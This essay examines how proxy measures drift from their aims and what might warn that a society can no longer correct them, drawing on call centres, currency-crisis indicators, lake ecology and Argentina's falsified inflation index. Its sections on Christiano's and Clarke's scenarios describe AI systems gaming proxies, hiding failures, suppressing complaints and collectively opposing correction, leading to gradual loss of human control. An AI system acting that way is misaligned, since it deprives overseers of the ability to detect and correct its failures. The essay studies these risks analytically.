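# Warning signs that a society is losing the ability to correct proxy drift

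## What proxy drift is and what correcting it requires

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of an aim that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores in place of education, governments use gross domestic product in place of welfare, and universities use citation counts in place of judging research. Proxy drift occurs when what a proxy rewards gradually diverges from the aim people chose it to serve. Drift is common, and people often correct it by noticing it, agreeing that it has happened, and changing or dropping the measure. It is much less clear whether a society can lose the ability to do this, and whether people could see the loss coming. These questions come up mostly in writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, because AI systems pursue measurable targets unusually well and take over work from the people best placed to notice when a target no longer serves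 its aim.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone uses it to steer people. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, which quotes both, explains that people change their behaviour in response to the measure, and the link between the number and the aim depended on how they behaved before.

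### A call centre judged on call length

Consider an agent who spends 300 minutes a day on the phone, and a manager who wants customers' problems solved but has figures only for how long calls last. The manager starts to reward short calls. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

| Average call | Calls a day | Share of problems solved | Problems solved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 80% | 48 |
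| 4 minutes | 75 | 76% | 57 |
| 3 minutes | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| 2 minutes | 150 | 20% | 30 |

At first the agent drops the small talk, and everybody gains. After that the agent saves time by giving half-answers. The manager's figure, average call length, improves in every row. An agent can also lower it by hanging up on customers. If an agent takes 60 five-minute calls and cuts off another 10 after six seconds each, the 70 calls total 301 minutes, an average of 4.3 minutes. The average has dropped by 14%, but ten customers have to call again.

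Agents at an Israeli bank's small call centre hung up on customers to get extra rest, according to *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005), which examined a year of the centre's records. From January to October 1999, 7% of the calls that agents took lasted under ten seconds. The manager discovered the hang-ups and took steps against them in October, and in November and December the share was 2%. Brown and colleagues say that such hang-ups often come from incentive schemes that put too much weight on short calls, though they do not report that this bank had one. They also mention that call centres typically keep only averages over blocks of time, often half an hour. A run of hang-ups looks the same as a run of quick, competent answers in these averages, so telling them apart requires the individual call records.

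The rise and fall in the table's last column is an instance of a more general pattern. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth uses a model in which the state of the world is a list of features. The true value of a state depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. Neth cites a theorem from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that when someone pushes the proxy as high as it will go, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, one could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts, and get a higher score. Neth adds that pushing the proxy to its limit leaves things worse than they are now if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and matters so much that no other improvement could make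 up for reducing it to that minimum. The theorem covers only the end point, not how fast anyone gets there.

Choosing a better proxy at the outset helps less than one might hope. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* stresses that people have to build proxies with limited time and resources. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept the paper, but that information does not exist yet.

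### The steps of correction

At the bank, one manager could apparently do everything needed to correct the drift. In a larger institution, the work is split among different people and has five steps: someone measures the aim independently, someone competent recognises the failure, people agree on it, a reform passes, and people can leave the old system.

Independent measurement means data on the aim from people who neither run the proxy nor are judged by it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) cites a widely used health-risk algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their health needs. It gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and the fault went largely unnoticed until outside researchers audited the algorithm. Something similar happens inside companies. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), a catalogue of failures in deployed AI systems, includes a system that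 passed every short-term check while moving away from its real goal. The items that drew the most clicks turned out to have no particular long-term value. The evidence was in slow signals, such as a dip in user retention, which other teams held and rarely sampled.

Someone still has to interpret the data. Neth considers a modest remedy for drift: optimise the proxy, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. This requires someone who can tell whether things are improving, even if no one can measure the aim exactly. Neth thinks this is often hard to tell, because the effects may come late or things may be getting worse for an unrelated reason. People who have done the work themselves presumably stand a better chance, so it matters how many people can still do a delegated task, meaning work that people once did and have since handed to an automated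 system.

The remaining steps are political and practical. After one person recognises the problem, others have to accept it too. The reform then has to get through an institution that may have legal or organisational reasons to keep optimising a failing measure. Finally, leaving a system and replacing it takes money and time and disrupts service. When nobody can bear the burden of changing a bad arrangement, it persists even if everyone knows it is bad, a state called lock-in.

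### Christiano's scenario

Much of the discussion of how a whole society might get stuck goes back to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019), a forum post by a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano notes that you can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is a different sort of task, because there is no quick way to score it. Reducing reported crime and preventing crime differ in the same way. Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever scores well, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

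Institutions will use this power anyway, with proxies. A police force trying to reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security might at first do so by policing better. Christiano thinks it will eventually do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people can fix such problems by improving the proxy or banning the worst abuses. Then the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand the task to more trial and error, which again needs something easy to measure. In the end, large attempts at repair are "opposed by the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

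A system that has learned to keep complaints low will tend to work against any change that would raise them, including an honest complaints procedure. This opposition need not involve malice or even a plan. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano named two obstacles to rolling such changes back: people would have no other options left, and the collective system would be powerful enough to stop them.

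In this scenario, Christiano expects no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. People will be getting richer, informed opinion will be divided, and a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. Christiano added in the comments that the whole period might look brief to an onlooker, which would make slow-moving warning signs less useful. Christiano did not think this was the most likely future, and gave as the median outcome that people solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe. The scenario overlaps with what other writers call gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

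### Why people might not simply stop

Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes five mechanisms that could keep people from reversing course even after they saw the trouble. The first three mostly delay repair, and the last two could make the failure permanent. Neither Clarke nor Christiano derives the five warning signs from these mechanisms. The pairing of mechanisms with signs below is an inference, and it is looser for some mechanisms than others.

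Clarke's example of short-term incentives is predictive policing in the United States. A department with a crime target and a tight budget does better buying a cheap algorithm than paying staff to think through its biases. A chief who gives up the algorithm risks a worse crime figure and a stalled career, so nobody gains by acting alone. One would therefore expect many institutions to endorse reforms that few carry out. Independent data would probably become scarcer too, since a survey costs money this year and doesn't help anyone meet a target.

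Regulatory capture, in which the people who profit from a measure shape the rules governing it in their favor, should also be visible in failed reforms, though these would tend to fail before they are adopted. Clarke points to Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to introduce new rules.

Genuine ambiguity is a subtler mechanism. While the targets are improving, someone who thinks all is well can cite figures, and someone who disagrees may have only a vague sense that the world could be better. The person with figures will usually win, so people would settle such disputes only by the metric in question, even if both sides argue in good faith.

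One sign of dependency would be that people keep using a system despite evidence that it does harm. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that electricity was going to make the long-run future worse. People would look for modifications and try to undermine the research, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity, because doing so would be too hard. A sign of deskilling would be that fewer people can do the work delegated to AI. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools would close to save money. In a talk titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano also said the most likely risk arises in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

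Opposition is the hardest to pair with a single sign. Clarke imagines an automated police service that has to minimise complaints by the end of the day and gives better protection to people who do not file any. The number of complaints falls, and anyone who doubts that the streets are safer has little other evidence to use. A more general system might cut funding for research on alternatives or divide its opponents' attention, and the signs would then be less independent data and more failed reforms.

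Clarke finds precedents in climate policy, the spread of farming and the colonisation of New Zealand. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land for guns, because rival tribes devastated those without them, and early trade with the British made Māori better off. When British aims later diverged from Māori aims, the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. This is a good parallel for losing control in steps, but proxies play little part in it, and Clarke calls the historical argument far from decisive. Clarke also chose cases in which the mechanisms operated, and left it to others to look for cases in which they did not.

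### The case that drift alone proves little

Cases of successful repair are not hard to find. The bank manager dealt with the hang-ups within the year. In New York, figures from the police tracking system CompStat influenced officers' promotion and pay, and officers began to under-report crime. By Clarke's account, the official figure for one year showed an 80% fall in crime, while officers in interviews estimated about 40%. The tampering eventually came out, as did the fault in the health-risk algorithm. Drift occurs wherever people compete on a measure, so even a society that corrects it well would be full of it. Tobias Baumann, commenting on Christiano's post, called these perennial issues that AI might make better or worse. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024) argues that a varied and changing pool of participants mitigates the problem.

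Drift need not do net harm, because maximising a crude target can still improve on a bad status quo. In Neth's simplest example, two goods, x and y, count equally towards the total, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Someone who maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 if they started with 2 of each.

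One critic of Christiano's first scenario thinks people normally apply a new method everywhere, notice where it gives silly answers, and stop. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimisation in the late 1940s, did this when he used it to plan his diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever the computer came up with, and the menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, got 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more rounds went back to common sense. At the end of the 2010s, the critic also asked why so little of the predicted damage was visible when machine learning was already in wide use, and why ease of measurement should matter more than, say, the availability of large data sets.

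Dantzig, however, controlled every step of correction himself. He could recognize a reasonable meal, and he could ignore the output. Christiano's scenario concerns systems that act without waiting for approval, in an economy they largely run. As for the missing evidence, by 2026 *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* had listed the pattern among failures in working systems. People did eventually detect it there, so the case partly supports both sides.

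Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected people would probably solve the first scenario by default, because they could use capable AI to improve their reasoning. Shah was more sympathetic in replies to Clarke, and expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition, though the other three mechanisms were also relevant. The policing example did not persuade Shah, who thought people might well prefer a biased algorithm with less crime and lower costs to human bias with more crime and higher costs. Clarke conceded the point but added that using the algorithm now might entrench it.

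They also disagreed about detection. Clarke thought the CompStat tampering came out because outsiders can see into human institutions to some extent, and feared that machine-learning systems would be more opaque. Shah answered that these systems are easier to inspect than people, so replacing individuals with them should make little difference, but that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to inspect. Another commenter, Ofer, doubted even the claim about individuals, because people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page but can't do the same with Facebook's feed.

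Shah's ranking fits the repaired cases fairly well. CompStat had bad incentives and misleading figures for years, which slowed correction but didn't prevent it, because officers still knew what crimes they had seen and could tell an interviewer. A society that had lost such people, or had no other source of data, would find the same amount of drift harder to correct. Each of the five signs therefore concerns one step of correction. Researchers would need to test whether any of the signs changes early enough to act on, as economists have done for currency crises and ecologists for lakes.

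1. Independent data on the aim become scarcer, because the people who gather them lose money, staff, access or permission to publish.
2. Fewer people can do the delegated task well enough to tell when the automated system has done it badly.
3. Reforms of the measure keep failing, whether they die before adoption or institutions adopt them and go on using the old measure to hand out money and jobs.
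4. The cost of leaving an automated system, in money, time and lost service, keeps rising.
5. People settle disputes about whether a metric works by consulting that same metric, and give no weight to other evidence.

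## How warning signs have been tested: currency crises and lakes

A leading indicator has to change early enough before an event for someone to act, and it has to change noticeably more often before events than at other times. Many candidates look good in hindsight, because anyone who searches enough statistics from before a disaster will find some that moved. A fairer test is to write down the rule first and then count every result, including the times when the sign appeared and no event followed. Economists have done this for currency crises. Ecologists started with a theory of why warning signs should appear and then tested it on a lake.

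### The signals method

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's currency, and its government either lets the exchange rate fall or spends its foreign reserves to hold it up. In *Leading indicators of currency crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed a system for predicting such crises. They used monthly data from 20 developed and developing countries for 1970 to 1995. For each country, they combined the monthly falls in the exchange rate and in reserves into one index, and they counted a crisis whenever the index rose more than three standard deviations above its mean.

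They then took 15 candidate indicators, such as export growth, bank deposits and the gap between the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices) and its trend. An indicator gives a signal in any month when it crosses a set threshold. The signal is right if a crisis follows within 24 months, and otherwise it is a false alarm. Every month therefore belongs in one of four cells:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
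|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (right alarm) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (missed) | D (rightly silent) |

The noise-to-signal ratio is [B/(B+D)] ÷ [A/(A+C)], the share of quiet months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. An indicator unrelated to crises gives signals equally often in both kinds of month, so its ratio is about 1, and better indicators have lower ratios. A laxer threshold catches more crises but also causes more false alarms, so for each indicator the method uses the threshold with the lowest ratio.

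The threshold is the same percentile of each country's own history, so its value differs between countries. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, puts the cut-off for the worst tenth of months for reserves at a loss of about 22% over a year in Korea, 9% in Thailand and 50% in Mexico. A 25% loss would therefore be a signal in Korea and Thailand but not in Mexico.

The ratio also counts months rather than crises, so an indicator can score well and still miss many crises. In Edison's larger sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate had the best ratio of any indicator but ranked only fifteenth by the share of crises before which it gave at least one signal. It gave many correct signals before some crises, because the currency had been overvalued for a long time, but none before many others.

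### Why most alarms can be false

Even when an indicator has a good ratio, most of its warnings can be false. Suppose that 10 of 100 institutions will fail within the warning window, and that the indicator is present in 7 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90.

| | Fails | Survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Sign absent | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is (18/90) ÷ (7/10), or about 0.29, which would be excellent for a currency indicator. But only 7 of the 25 alarms (28%) are right.

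To judge how far to trust a sign, we need a rough idea of the base rate, the share of all institutions that fail, whether or not they show the sign. The odds of failure after an alarm equal the odds beforehand divided by the noise-to-signal ratio. Here the odds beforehand are 10 to 90, and dividing by 0.29 gives about 7 to 18, so the sign is right 28% of the time. If half of all institutions were going to fail, the same sign would be right 78% of the time. If only one in a hundred were, it would be right about 3% of the time.

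A sign that is right 28% of the time may still be useful. In the example, an institution with the sign is seven times as likely to fail as one without it (28% against 4%). That seems accurate enough to justify auditing 25 institutions to find 7 failing ones, but not to justify sacking the management of all 25.

### The test of 1997

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how well the method would have prepared someone in late 1996 for the Asian crises of the following year. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995 and applied them to 23 countries from May 1995 to December 1996. They combined the indicators into one estimated probability of crisis, with more weight on those that had low noise-to-signal ratios, and treated anything above 25% as an alarm. The counts are in country-months:

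| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

A crisis followed 37% of the alarms, compared with 27% of all months, so the alarms were slightly better than guessing. Three quarters of the pre-crisis months passed without an alarm. The noise-to-signal ratio was about 0.61. With a stricter cutoff of 50%, five out of six alarms would have been right, but they would have missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

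The results for individual countries are less encouraging. Throughout 1996 the estimated risk stayed below 17% in Thailand, where the crises began, and in Indonesia. It was above 30% in Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which went on to have a crisis by the method's definition. Berg and Pattillo answered the question in their title "yes, but not very well". Still, the two rival models they tested did no better than guessing, and the ratings agency Moody's had not warned of the crises either.

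Edison judged the method somewhat more favorably. With more countries and more indicators, the number of signals in Thailand reached six in May and June 1997. But Thailand devalued in July, and two months is little time to repair a banking system. Edison concluded that such a system is useful for choosing which countries to examine more closely but can't replace that examination.

Both papers also show how easily a test can make a warning system look better than it is. One of the failed rivals seemed to work after all when the economist Aaron Tornell revised it in 1998, fitted it to the crises of 1994 and 1995, and used it to forecast 1997. But he made the revisions after the 1997 crises had happened, and other researchers found that the revised model did badly on the crises of 1998. Berg and Pattillo remark drily, "We can be confident that future papers will predict past crises," and therefore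 insist on testing a model against events that come after its design.

What counts as a crisis can change too as new data are added. Edison found five crises in Malaysia using data up to April 1995, but only one, in 1997, using data up to 1999. The 1997 crisis was so severe that it raised the mean and standard deviation of the whole series, and the earlier ones no longer stood out. Institutional failures could likewise go uncounted if people judge them against the latest scandal.

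### Slow recovery as a warning

Shallow lakes can be clear and full of plants, or murky and full of algae. Each state tends to maintain itself. For instance, plants hold the sediment down, which keeps the water clear enough for them to grow. As fertiliser washes in, the clear state becomes less stable, though the lake looks much the same until it turns murky. Cutting the fertiliser back to its earlier level may then not bring the plants back.

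A system losing stability is usually pictured as a ball in a valley that is getting shallower. The ball stays at the bottom, so an observer who looks only at its position notices nothing, but after a nudge it rolls back more slowly than it used to. Physicists knew about this effect, called critical slowing down, long before ecologists took it up. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, credit Scheffer and colleagues, along with Carpenter and Brock, with starting the serious work on turning it into statistical warnings for ecosystems.

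A one-line model shows why slow recovery should leave traces in ordinary data. Let x be the distance of the lake from its usual state, and let

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where a, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance still present one step later. Write s² for the variance of the noise and V for the variance of x. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, V is the same at each step, so V = a²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1−a²). The half-life, the time a disturbance takes to shrink by half, is ln(0.5)/ln(a).

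| a | Variance of x | Half-life of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 s² | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 5.26 s² | 6.6 steps |

The shocks are equally large in both rows, but the variance is about four times as high in the second because the effects of old shocks haven't fully faded when new ones arrive. Each value also resembles the one before it more closely, which means the autocorrelation is higher. In this model, the correlation between neighbouring values is a. Both quantities are worth checking because bigger shocks alone would raise the variance without changing the autocorrelation.

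Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried this on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass, their predators. They compared it with a neighbouring lake where bass already dominated. They added 42 bass in 2008 and 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held nearly 1,300 young bass. The small fish declined, larger plankton took over, and the amount of algae began to fluctuate. By August 2010 the food web looked much like the neighbouring lake's.

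Over three summers, the team's sensors measured chlorophyll, which tracks the amount of algae, every five minutes. For stretches of 2009 and the first half of 2010, chlorophyll varied far more than in the neighbouring lake, its autocorrelation was close to one, and its estimated rate of recovery from small disturbances was close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the warnings came more than a year before the change was complete.

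That is a real success for the theory, but a warning before the food web began to reorganise would have met a higher standard. The team acknowledges that the signals came after the change had started, though before it was complete. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* points out that a transition itself raises variance and autocorrelation, so a test for early warnings has to use only data from before the transition starts. The lake experiment also did not test whether removing the bass at the first warning would have saved the old food web.

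The conditions were also nearly ideal, because the team applied the pressure slowly, knew what it was, and had an undisturbed lake nearby. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* gives the need for intense and continuous monitoring as the drawback.

### Collapses without warning, and warnings without collapse

Slowing down precedes a collapse only if something is gradually weakening the system's tendency to recover. A healthy lake can also collapse because of an unlucky shock or a change that comes faster than it can adjust to. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list both among the transitions that may come with no slowing beforehand. They also describe models in which recovery speeds up and variance falls as the collapse approaches, because the valley representing the stable state gets narrower instead of flatter. An observer watching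 for bigger swings would wrongly conclude that the system was becoming more stable.

Early warning signals can also give false alarms. According to Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, whole classes of systems always show the signals although they have no critical transitions.

The way researchers choose their cases creates a less obvious problem. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare it to a mistake in a Californian trial. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the court convicted a man who matched. The state's supreme court reversed the verdict in 1968. Any given innocent person may be very unlikely to match, but a few innocent people in a large city might, and the police had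 gone looking for someone who did.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that normally return to a healthy size but die out if they fall below a critical number. They kept all conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but some populations still died out by chance. The researchers took 266 of these, cut each record off just before the population fell below the critical number, and looked for rising variance and autocorrelation. These signs appeared more often in the 266 records than in the simulations as a whole. A population that falls to the critical number by chance has to get there through several declines in quick succession, and in the data such a run looks like slow recovery.

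Boettiger and Hastings do not count these warnings as correct, even though the populations did collapse. When the warning came, each population still tended strongly to return to its normal size and would probably have recovered. Someone who issued warnings on this basis would mostly be wrong. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, in which researchers follow every copy and not just those that collapse.

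The same bias can affect any study of institutions that starts from well-known failures. Suppose researchers examine 10 scandals and find that independent data had become scarcer before 7 of them. This fills in only the left-hand column of the table of 100 institutions above. The sign is a good one if it was also present in 18 of the 90 institutions that had no scandal, but worthless if it was present in 63 of them, because the noise-to-signal ratio would then be 1. The researchers can't tell which is true from the 10 scandals alone. Clarke's historical precedents for losing control have this weakness.

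### What carries over to institutions

The four-cell table can be applied directly to institutions. To fill it in, researchers would have to define failure in advance, set a warning window, and include institutions that did not fail. It also seems sensible to judge each institution against its own past. Berg and Pattillo borrow an analogy from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, in which a doctor looking for illness may well ask whether a patient has lost weight rather than compare the patient's weight with a standard chart. Similarly, a statistical office with 300 staff may be healthy, but it deserves a closer look if it had 600 five years ago.

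The lack of data is a much bigger obstacle. The original currency study drew on roughly 6,000 country-months and some 70 crises, and later models were still poor at predicting crises. The lake sensors took 288 readings a day. An institution might revise an important measure once in ten years, far too seldom to calculate a meaningful variance or autocorrelation.

Unlike lakes, people can also react to warnings. Berg and Pattillo note that a government might see the signal and prevent the crisis, in which case a useful alarm is counted as a false one. They add that an early warning system might stop working once it is published. This is close to Goodhart's law, applied to the warning itself. For example, if officials know that outsiders are counting the independent surveys they fund, they can keep the number up by funding small surveys that nobody uses.

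Ecologists mostly infer recovery time from fluctuations because they can't easily measure it directly. For institutions, the nearest equivalent is the time from a proven failure of a measure to its repair. If a school system took two years to fix a discredited test in the 1990s and takes eight years to fix a similar one now, its capacity for correction has probably weakened, even if it eventually fixes the test. No one appears to have measured repair times, either across institutions or in one institution over several decades, so there is no evidence yet on whether longer repair times come before a loss of the ability to correct. The lake results don't supply that evidence, because nobody has shown that institutions behave like a ball in a valley. A government can close a statistical office overnight without any slowing beforehand.

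One awkward choice in measuring it would be when to start counting. At the Israeli bank, correction took nine months or more from the first recorded hang-ups, but apparently only a few weeks from when the manager discovered them. The longer figure mostly reflects how well the bank could detect the problem, and the shorter one how well it could act on it.

The average repair time also leaves out failures that nobody has repaired. If institutions repaired three of five discredited measures after one, two and three years, and the other two are still in use after ten, the average is two years, but it omits the cases that matter most. The average is also a lagging indicator, because a repair that takes ten years is counted only after ten years. The share of proven failures still unrepaired after two years, which is three in five in this example, would avoid both problems.

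The hardest question is who decides that a failure is proven. If independent data have disappeared, or if people judge the metric only by its own results, no failure is ever proven and there is no starting point for measuring repair time. Such an institution would have no slow repairs on its record, so anyone using repair time as a warning sign would also need to count unresolved complaints.

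## Argentina's consumer price index, 2007 to 2016: independent prices suppressed and restored

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods and services. Argentina's national statistics institute, INDEC, compiles the country's index. For almost nine years from 2007, the government published inflation figures that were far too low.

Officials falsified the index itself, which is manipulation rather than proxy drift, but correcting a wrong figure takes the same steps whatever the cause. The first step is independent measurement, which the Argentine government attacked but did not manage to destroy. The case therefore gives some idea of what happens to the later steps when independent data become scarce but are still available.

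### The takeover of INDEC

Annual inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo 2013) reports that in January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics agency, and dismissed the people who calculated the index. La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos* reports a court's finding that Moreno, a senior trade official, had abused his office from at least Easter 2006 by urging INDEC staff to give him data protected by statistical secrecy and to change how they compiled the index.

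Official annual inflation stayed below 9.7% throughout 2007, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30% by the end of the year. Expectations don't measure actual inflation, but provincial governments were also publishing figures that conflicted with INDEC's, and private economists had started tracking the prices of small baskets of goods. The government replied that these samples were small and unrepresentative, which was a reasonable objection to a basket of a few dozen goods.

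### Measuring prices from outside

Alberto Cavallo, an economist at MIT, collected a much larger sample online. From October 2007, a program visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain every day and saved the price of every product for sale. The code of a web page puts the same markers around every price, so a program can use them to collect thousands of prices in one pass.

Cavallo combined the prices into an index by following the official method as closely as possible. Suppose the price of one carton of milk rises by 21% and the price of another doesn't change. The milk category then rises by 10%, because the geometric mean of the two price ratios is √(1.21 × 1) = 1.10. If cleaning products rise by 4% and milk has twice their weight in INDEC's basket, the two categories together rise by (2 × 10 + 4)/3 = 8%.

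Cavallo did the same in four other Latin American countries, to check that supermarket websites could reproduce an honest official index. The online index came close to the official one in all four. These are average annual inflation rates for the study period, which ended in March 2011, and the official rates cover only the kinds of goods that supermarkets sell:

| Country | Online | Official |
|---|---|---|
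| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Online prices in Argentina more than doubled between October 2007 and March 2011, while the official consumer price index rose 35%.

The online data came from one supermarket chain in one city, left out services, and covered just under half of the official index by weight. Cavallo therefore repeated the comparison with a second supermarket that had richer customers, then with only the 597 products that had been under price controls, and finally with a copy of INDEC's own basic food basket. The gap between online and official inflation remained each time. The food basket rose 91% online and 31% officially. When striking farmers blocked the roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the basket's online price jumped, while its official price hardly changed. A divergence between the chain's online and shop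 prices is also unlikely to explain the gap. If shop prices had followed the official index, online customers would have ended up paying nearly 50% more than customers in the shops.

The official inflation rate rose and fell with the online rate but stayed lower. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of each day's online inflation. This suggests that someone was reducing the final total, which only a handful of people saw, and leaving the thousands of individual prices alone. This is an inference from the numbers, since Cavallo could not see inside INDEC.

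Provincial and city statistics offices provided another check, which could include services. In the city of Buenos Aires, the Dirección General de Estadística y Censos (2015) found that the prices of goods rose by 1.3% and those of services by 1.6% in December 2014, so its overall figure must lie between the two. Notife's *Para el Indec, la inflación de 2014 fue del 23,9%* gives INDEC's figure for the same month as 1% and that of private consultancies as 1.87%. One month's difference between a city and a country proves little. Over 2014 as a whole, though, the prices of services in the city rose by 37.3%, while INDEC put total inflation at 23.9% and the consultancies at 38.5%.

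These offices were easier to silence than a program running abroad, because the provinces relied heavily on federal money. By the time Cavallo's paper appeared, seven of the offices had announced that they would stop publishing their own estimates.

### Fines, and figures published through Congress

In February 2011 the government fined private economic consultancies 500,000 pesos each, about $125,000, under a law against misleading advertising. The American Statistical Association (2011) complained to the United Nations that the law dated from the military dictatorship and that officials had reportedly begun to threaten prison. Its letter came with a list of a dozen targets.

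Marval, O'Farrell & Mairal's *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013) reports that when the authority imposed the fines, it accepted no evidence except INDEC's own reports on the consultancies' methods. INDEC, whose figures were in dispute, therefore supplied all the evidence against its critics, which is close to the fifth warning sign. The law firm represented one of the parties fined, so it was not neutral.

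Graciela Bevacqua, whom the government had removed from INDEC in 2007, was among those fined. LatinNews reported that she had measured inflation of 1.6% for February 2011, compared with the official figure of 0.7%.

The consultancies kept collecting prices but mostly stopped publishing them. Some secretly passed their figures to the congressional committee on freedom of expression, which made them public every month, according to MercoPress (2011). A judge subpoenaed newspapers for information about the consultants and their clients. The "Congress index" was an average of about half a dozen private estimates. Opposition deputies presented it at monthly announcements, one of which is covered in MercoPress' *Argentine ‘Congress inflation’ in August reached 1.89%, double the official index* (2011). The index kept a rival number in the news, but its unnamed sources made it harder to check than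 an index with a published method, and the politicians presenting it had an interest in high inflation figures.

The fines could not reach Cavallo's data collection. *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon 2016) says that being able to collect prices from outside the country proved particularly useful once the fines began.

In May 2013 four of the five panels of the federal appeals court quashed seven of the fines. In six of those cases, the judges held that a report on prices is not advertising, so the law did not apply.

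### The IMF's censure and the index of 2014

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must give it accurate data. In July 2011 the IMF welcomed Argentina's promise to work with its staff on better figures (IMF 2011), but Cavallo thought the collaboration was mainly a way to avoid sanctions. On 1 February 2013 the IMF censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP data and gave it until 29 September to fix them (IMF 2013). The IMF had never done this to a member before (Gulf News, *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*).

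Argentina missed the deadline but launched a new national index in early 2014. CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, lists price rises of 3.7% for January and 3.4% for February. The think tank Libertad y Progreso judged in *Libertades económicas en la Argentina* (2014) that the new index started close to provincial and private estimates. It also pointed out that INDEC issued no corrected figures for earlier years, and so never had to admit that the old ones were false.

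The improvement lasted a few months. For 2014 as a whole, the official rate was 62% of the private estimate, compared with about 42% of Cavallo's online rate in the earlier period. The two comparisons use different private measures, but they suggest that the censure moved the official figure part of the way toward private estimates without a change of government.

By then the government probably did not believe its own statistics. It had raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which makes sense only if prices were rising much faster than INDEC reported. Cristina Kirchner, the president in those years, later said in a speech that inflation had reached 38% in 2014. La Voz's *El momento en el que Cristina Kirchner reconoció que el Indec mentía* points out that this was the opposition's estimate.

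### Rebuilding the index

Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. On 7 January 2016, his government declared a statistical emergency in *Decreto 55/2016* (Boletín Oficial, 2016). It stated that INDEC could not supply reliable data on prices, that the agency's administration had been irregular since 2006, and that unqualified people had sometimes replaced its technical supervisors.

Bevacqua returned as technical director. She planned to bring back displaced staff, some of whom still worked elsewhere in INDEC or at the economy ministry, according to El Cronista's *El Indec suspende difusión de datos hasta tener revisión de recursos humanos*. INDEC temporarily stopped publishing an index and recommended those of San Luis province and Buenos Aires City instead. *Resolución 17/2016* (2016) of the Ministerio de Hacienda y Finanzas Públicas also replaced INDEC's index with the city's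 in the official coefficient for adjusting payments to inflation.

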